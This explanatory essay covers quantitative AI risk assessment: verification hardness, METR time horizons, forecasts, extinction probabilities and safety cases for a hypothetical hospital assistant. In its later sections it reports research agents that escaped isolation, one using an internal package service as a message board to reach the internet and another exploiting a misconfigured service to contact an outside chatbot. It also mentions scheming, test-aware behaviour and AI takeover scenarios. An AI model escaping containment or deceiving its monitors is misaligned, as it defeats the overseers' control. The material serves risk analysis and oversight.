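The refutation doesn't apply to a limit on language models from Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, because their limit rests on a 1960s theorem that machines can solve more problems with more computing time. A model that takes about N² steps on a prompt of length N can't carry out every task that needs N³ steps. But Web Directions explains that this applies to a model working without tools, and the Sikkas say that several models together can do more.

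### What NP-hardness means for a verifier

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is that hard. A simple construction shows why. Give a network one input for each switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The condition "a is on, or b is on, or c is off" becomes

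1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Add up these values for all m conditions, and subtract a penalty, which more ReLU neurons can compute, so that values between 0 and 1 never help. The output can reach m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly verify claims like "the output never exceeds m − 1" could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

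The refutation doesn't affect this construction, but it weakens what follows from it. Most experts believe that P differs from NP, which means that no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size, such as n³. This is unproven, but if it is true, no verifier handles all ReLU networks within such a bound. Before October, one could add that the worst cases took exponential time. Now the time might grow much more slowly than that, though still faster than every fixed power. For example, n^(log₂ log₂ n) eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but for n = 1,000 it is only about 10 billion steps, which a computer can run in seconds.

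None of this makes verification easy today. Even a much faster method for 3-SAT might not help, because turning a question about a network into a 3-SAT puzzle adds switches. Suppose a method solved a puzzle with n switches in 2^√n steps. With 400 switches, it would take about a million steps, while trying every setting would take about 10¹²⁰. But if a network with 1,000 neurons became a puzzle with a million switches, the method would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is also the number of ways 1,000 neurons can be on or off.

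NP-hardness also describes the worst case, not the particular networks people want to verify. The winner of the 2026 verification competition settled 94% of the competition's problems. Cryptographers have shown a stronger kind of result. If certain codes are secure, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test would detect.

Yao proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the corresponding label for problems that require showing that no bad input exists. He infers that the check could take longer than the age of the universe for powerful AI. CoNP-completeness doesn't support this inference, because it gives no running time for a system of any particular size, and since the refutation it no longer comes with a conjecture that would suggest one.

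He requires very capable systems to have an error rate of at most one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion tests without an error, however complicated the system is. At 1,000 tests a second, that would take about five weeks. Anyone who needs a guarantee for every input, including those an attacker would choose, still has to solve the hard problem.

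## Trend lines, forecasts and probabilities of catastrophe

Arguments that AI will become dangerous are mostly about systems nobody has built yet, so nobody can test or verify those systems. The evidence is usually a trend line through past models or an expert's probability, and both can look more exact than they are.

### Measuring AI by how long people take

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks against the clock, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as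 a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon.

METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

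The maker may tell the hospital that its assistant runs on a model with a 12-hour horizon. This means the model fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours of work, though it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed were more like new hires than staff who know the project. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence about how the assistant handles patients.

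### The latest values and their error bars

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A week later, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the model's interval was 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

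The improvement was soon too small for the next model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

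METR published a new version in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

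### How much the statistical criticisms matter

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap, although Sonnet was obviously better. When two models take the same tasks, overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equal. But METR agrees that the intervals are wide, and says that sharing the tasks makes comparisons only a bit more precise.

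In a research note from March, METR (2026) examined its own assumptions, mostly with Opus 4.6 as the example.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Falls from 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

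Oddly, extra successes on very easy tasks can shorten a model's horizon. The logistic curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails such tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Errors in the human times also tend to lengthen the horizon, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length.

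METR replies that reasonable alternatives generally produce estimates within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it gives no reason to trust the central estimate.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these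 estimates almost exactly matched METR's original chart, so the chart may be a good measure of ability even if its values can't be read as literal hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by less than five months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

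A good fit to the past also doesn't show how long a trend will last. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so the data can't yet show where the ceiling is. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

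### An index without units

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It is a latent-variable model, meaning that it explains observed scores by a quantity nobody observes. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

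A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 169 should score 71% on it, and one with 174 should score 80%. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so a model at 160 isn't "twice as capable" as one at 80. Equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in capability only if the logistic formula is right.

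In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is roughly four months of progress at that rate. Epoch said the result beat the earlier trend.

One record score can't show that the trend has changed. If chance moves each model's score about 2 points off the trend line, six models spread evenly over a year determine the slope to within about 5 points a year, which is enough to detect a doubling from 14 to 28. Six models within two months determine it only to within 28 points a year. A record also tends to be too high, like the best of many test runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score a week later makes Fable's result less likely to be a fluke, but both scores depend on the same kind of benchmarks.

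There is better evidence of faster progress over a longer period at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models, measured on this kind of index, were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so it excludes an unchanged rate. The cause is harder to establish. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well.

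A higher index score doesn't necessarily mean a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Jumps that come from the metric

If the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, steady improvement can look sudden on a test that gives credit only when every step is right.

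| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Accuracy per step rises by only 0.9 points between the last two rows, but success on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The same improvement barely shows on the ten-step test, because the score there was already close to 100%.

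In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly when scored with partial credit. This made the jumps easier to predict, but they still matter. All-or-nothing scoring measures the danger when, for example, an attacker needs to get 100 steps right to break into a hospital's records.

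### A forecast that depends on its curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI overtaking human researchers within a few years. One of the timeline models behind it extended METR's trend. In some of its simulations, growth was superexponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together take a finite time, because

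D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10D months, whatever its starting length. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the time shown below.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| One minute | 76 months | 37 months |

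In June 2025 a writer known as titotal criticised the model on these grounds, arguing that its curve nearly guaranteed an early date, had little justification and took little account of how capable current models were. Titotal also found that a graph the authors had publicised didn't match the curve in their model. The authors conceded some errors and revised the model, but they defended superexponential growth. They argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure, and the forecast date depends on both.

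It is still hard to tell how accurate the *AI 2027* scenario is. In tdo's thread, a commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the superexponential curve showed for the end of 2025. Mowshowitz, relying on METR's study of Anthropic, estimates that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the scenario's 80% horizons are over 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work.

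Naam also extrapolates METR's horizons from ECI scores and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Part of this gap could come from the jobs themselves, because even a perfect model can't reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the jobs that staff hand over are impossible as described. Naam discusses this objection, and his comparison is still a good warning against applying benchmark horizons to ordinary work.

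### What a probability of extinction means

A harm rate is the long-run share of uses that cause harm, but humanity can go extinct only once, so a probability of extinction is a degree of belief. Someone who says 5% considers extinction about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of 20. Anyone can check weather forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Forecasters can build a similar record on short-term political questions, but that record may not show how accurate they are on a question about the year 2100.

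In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and 3.9% among AI experts, according to figures quoted on the website of The Studies Show. The two groups hardly converged after reading each other's reasons and working in teams. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.961, or about 1.04.

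Surveys of researchers often use a different question. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) cites a median estimate of 5% for a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That wording sets no deadline and includes disasters short of extinction, so the figure isn't comparable with the tournament's.

The wording of questions can produce contradictory answers. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the discrepancy is more likely to have arisen because mentioning loss of control made a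 disaster easier to imagine.

### Ways to die and ways to survive

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They group scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who.

| Who intends to kill | Their example |
|---|---|
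| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, farmland goes to solar panels, and people starve |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | A group rehearses an attack in simulated worlds until the plan works |
| AI itself | AI systems take power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use them as raw material |

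The list is exhaustive because any such event either involves an intent to kill or doesn't. An attack meant for only some people counts as intentional if it ends up killing nearly everyone. A scenario that fits several classes is counted only in the earliest, so the probabilities of the five classes add up to the total. The paper gives no probabilities, and readers can't derive them from its stories. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening as told. But its class also contains every other story of the same kind, so the class may be much more probable than the story.

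*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers or a ban could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. If AI does become that powerful, its goals could keep it from destroying us, or people could detect and disable dangerous systems. Extinction requires all four to fail. The probability of extinction is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, and about 66% if each has a 90% chance.

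These methods can give the same person different answers. Someone who gives each of the five ways to die a 5% chance arrives at a 25% probability of catastrophe, but the same person might give each of the four ways to survive an even chance and arrive at 6%. It is worth trying both lists, since a large difference is a sign that the person's numbers aren't yet settled beliefs.

### Whether to use numbers at all

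Gowers is still uncertain about extinction risk and doesn't argue for a position on it. Until recently, his main argument against it was that an AI would need to want to kill us, and it wasn't clear that AI had wants. He now regards his old arguments as basic ones to which people who have studied the subject have long had replies. He asks readers who dismiss the risk for such reasons to answer those replies.

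He argues that mathematicians should help because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but nobody has measured the 0.1%. Work on AI safety could also have no effect or speed up AI development, so the calculation should average over those possibilities too.

Critics of such numbers say that they make guesses look like measurements, and that there is no record of human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. They also object that a single figure makes the outcome sound already settled, when it depends on what people decide. Forecasters can address this last objection by giving separate probabilities for separate decisions, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies race and 2% if governments agree on a treaty. With an even chance of a treaty, the overall figure is 6%, but a government deciding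 whether to sign needs the two separate figures.

People who refuse to give numbers are still guessing, and they can agree that there is a "serious risk" when one of them means 1% and another means 50%. With rough numbers, people can also check whether a disagreement matters for a decision. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but has drawbacks that people consider as bad as a million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the measure is worth taking if the risk is above about 0.12%, so the superforecasters and the AI experts should both support it. If the drawbacks are as bad as ten million deaths, the threshold is about 1.2%, and the two groups should disagree about whether to take it.

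## Combining tests, proofs and doubt into one safety case

The hospital has a proof about its login check, a test without failures, and doubts about both. Engineers combine such material in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. It has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

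### A safety case for the hospital assistant

Most safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Separating the argument from the evidence is useful because a reader can accept every test result and still reject the rule.

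The hospital's top claim might be that, over the next year, the assistant will disclose a record to somebody with no right to see it in at most one conversation in 100,000. Because of the login check, an answer can contain only records that the logged-in user may see. A leak therefore requires the assistant to send a record to somebody else, for example by putting a diagnosis in a message to the wrong clinic. Suppose it sends such messages in one conversation out of 50, and the maker runs 10,000 new tests of just that kind without a leak. By the rule of three, the leak rate over all conversations is at most

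1/50 × 3/10,000 = 6 in a million.

Without the proof, the maker would need 500,000 clean tests of ordinary conversations to get the same bound.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain only records the logged-in user may see | Proof about the login check and the separate copies of the model | The list of permissions is right, and the person typing is the one who logged in |
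| At most 3 in 10,000 conversations that send a message leak a record | 10,000 clean tests | The tests resemble the wards, the judge misses nothing, and the assistant doesn't behave better when it recognises a test |
| At most one conversation in 50 sends a message | The hospital's logs | Staff don't change how they use the assistant |
| If the leak rate reaches one in 1,000, the hospital will probably know within a month | The privacy officer reads 100 of each day's 1,000 conversations, chosen at random | The officer recognises a leak |

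The last sub-claim follows from the chance of finding at least one leak among 3,000 conversations, which is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%.

A good case also records objections and the replies to them. One objection is that nurses who move to another ward may keep their old permissions, and the reply is that the hospital compares the list with the staff rota every night. Another is that a doctor may walk away from an unlocked screen. Locking screens after two minutes reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety law uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

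### Why confidence doesn't add up

Suppose the privacy officer is 95% sure of each of the first three sub-claims. This is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in a confidence bound. The bound of 6 in a million needs all three to be true, and the chance of that ranges from 85%, if no two can fail together, to 95%, if they can only fail together. If they are independent, it is 86%. With 20 independent sub-claims it would be 36%, so a long, detailed case can deserve less confidence than any of its parts.

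Two separate arguments for the same claim strengthen it, because the claim still has support if only one of them is sound. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25% if they are independent, and as much as 5% if they rest on the same assumption.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert report that puts a risk at one in a million has really estimated the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

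P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation of the first would make no difference. The same doubts would barely change a claimed risk of 10%, which would become 9.9%.

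A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where people have every reason to be careful, studies suggest that about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.

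The second term is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the main conclusion of Critch's theorem on cooperating programs held despite a gap in its proof. Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument claims a risk is tiny, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. In response to the complaint that no argument can be free of doubt, they say that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million.

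They suggest judging the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For the hospital, the theory is probability theory, the model is the assumption that the test conversations were drawn independently and resemble those on the wards, and the calculation is a few lines of arithmetic. If the hospital is 99.9% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculation, it can be about 94% sure that the whole argument is sound.

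At 1,000 conversations a day, the top claim allows 3.65 leaks a year, and the bound of 6 in a million means at most 2.2. But suppose the leak rate would be one in 1,000 if the argument were flawed. A flawed argument would then mean 365 leaks a year, and the expected number, allowing for a 6% chance of a flaw, is

0.94 × 2.2 + 0.06 × 365 ≈ 24.

So the case fails once it includes the chance that its own argument is flawed. More clean tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but monitoring might. The privacy officer reads a tenth of the conversations, so on average about ten leaks will happen before the officer finds one. If the hospital switches the assistant off at that point, a flawed argument leads to about 10 leaks instead of 365, and the expected number falls to about 2.7, which is within the limit.

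The officer's check helps only if it catches leaks that the tests missed. If the tests missed them because nobody realised that a rare combination of details can identify a patient, the officer may miss them too.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the hospital runs two filters on outgoing messages, each of which misses 1% of leaks. The share that gets past both can be anything from 0%, if each catches whatever the other misses, to 1%, if they miss the same leaks. It is 0.01% only if they fail independently. With ρ as the correlation between their misses, the share is

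0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99.

A correlation of just 0.1 gives 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters. Two filters built on the same language model could easily have a higher correlation.

Safety cases often contain what Lee and colleagues call a barrier argument, in which several independent safeguards stand between the system and the harm. In their example, human review provides a second barrier if an automatic content filter fails. But if staff review only the messages the filter flags, they never see the ones it misses, so the review adds no protection against those.

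The hospital can measure the dependence between the two filters by planting known leaks. Out of 10,000 planted leaks, the first filter should miss about 100, and the hospital can count how many of those the second one catches. Even if the second filter catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of leaks that both miss is 0.03%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 planted leaks.

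OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart from each other and from the internet, but both safeguards failed together before the agents attacked Hugging Face, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board by writing files to it, then reached the internet through the same service. Multiplying the failure rates of the two separations would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

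### What prior belief and a clean record support together

A proof about the login check gives assessors a reason, before any test begins, to expect few leaks. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, combines this kind of evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible leak rate, and few people could defend one. In the conservative version, assessors state only the parts of the prior they have evidence for. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how the method then finds the most cautious result that any prior fitting those statements would give.

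Say the hospital's assessor is 90% sure that the leak rate is at most one in a million, and says nothing more. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, proved which prior is the worst in such cases. It puts the whole 90% at exactly one in a million and the remaining 10% at a single higher rate q. Let c be the assessor's belief, y the rate it refers to, k the number of clean conversations so far and m the number still to come. The probability that the next m are all clean is then at least the smallest value, over all q above y, of

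[c(1 − y)^(k+m) + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [c(1 − y)^k + (1 − c)(1 − q)^k].

For 10,000 clean test conversations and 10,000 more to come, the worst leak rate q is about 7 in 100,000 conversations. If the rate were much higher, a leak would probably have appeared in the tests, and if it were much lower, a later leak would be unlikely.

| Belief that the leak rate is at most one in a million | Guaranteed chance of 10,000 clean conversations, before testing | The same, after 10,000 clean tests |
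|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Without any prior belief, the method guarantees nothing, because it has to allow for a prior under which a leak is likely in nearly every conversation. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the obvious objection is that the 90% is a guess.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, replies that when people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough probabilities that experts derive from qualitative evidence. That is true, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any number. A better reply is that the hospital can run the calculation backwards. If it wants at least a 95% chance of 10,000 clean conversations, the prior belief has to be at least 85%. People can then argue about whether the proof, the quality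 of the engineering and the record of similar systems justify 85%. This is still a judgment, and someone other than the maker should make it, because a maker with a product to sell will easily convince itself that 85% is justified.

The calculation also assumes that conversations succeed or fail independently. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conservative results significantly. They add that the most conservative prior depends on the question. An assessor who wants a bound on the leak rate itself has to find that prior again.

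### Safety cases for the most powerful models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI companies write safety cases and governments encourage them to. Many papers followed. In a January 2026 review, Lee and colleagues studied 112 publications on safety cases and structured safety arguments. They found that authors often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline is safe or saying how many failures would be acceptable. Many don't state how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence has to be, and at most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring of the system in use.

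Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that most AI safety cases justify a finished system on the grounds that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also argue from the decisions they made throughout design, and test results are only part of their case. Without a record of those decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they discuss, thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start of development. This seems right about good safety cases, but an author who already knows what the conclusion has to be will still be tempted to argue towards it.

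They also found that the vast majority of these analyses are qualitative. One number they cite comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. That rate is different from a stated confidence that a whole system is safe.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards what they want. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

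In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it reaches each wider group of users. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. On 20 September, a research agent exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs separate sub-claims about detecting a failure and stopping it in time.

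Anthropic publishes risk reports, which outside reviewers have examined. METR, a nonprofit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. These reviews are stronger evidence than a company's own assurances, although "low" is as vague as "serious risk".

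Reviewers are getting closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. The hospital's small case does make such a claim, that at most 6 conversations in a million leak a record. If that is true, the privacy officer has less than a 2% chance of finding a leak in the first month, so finding one would be strong evidence that the case is wrong.
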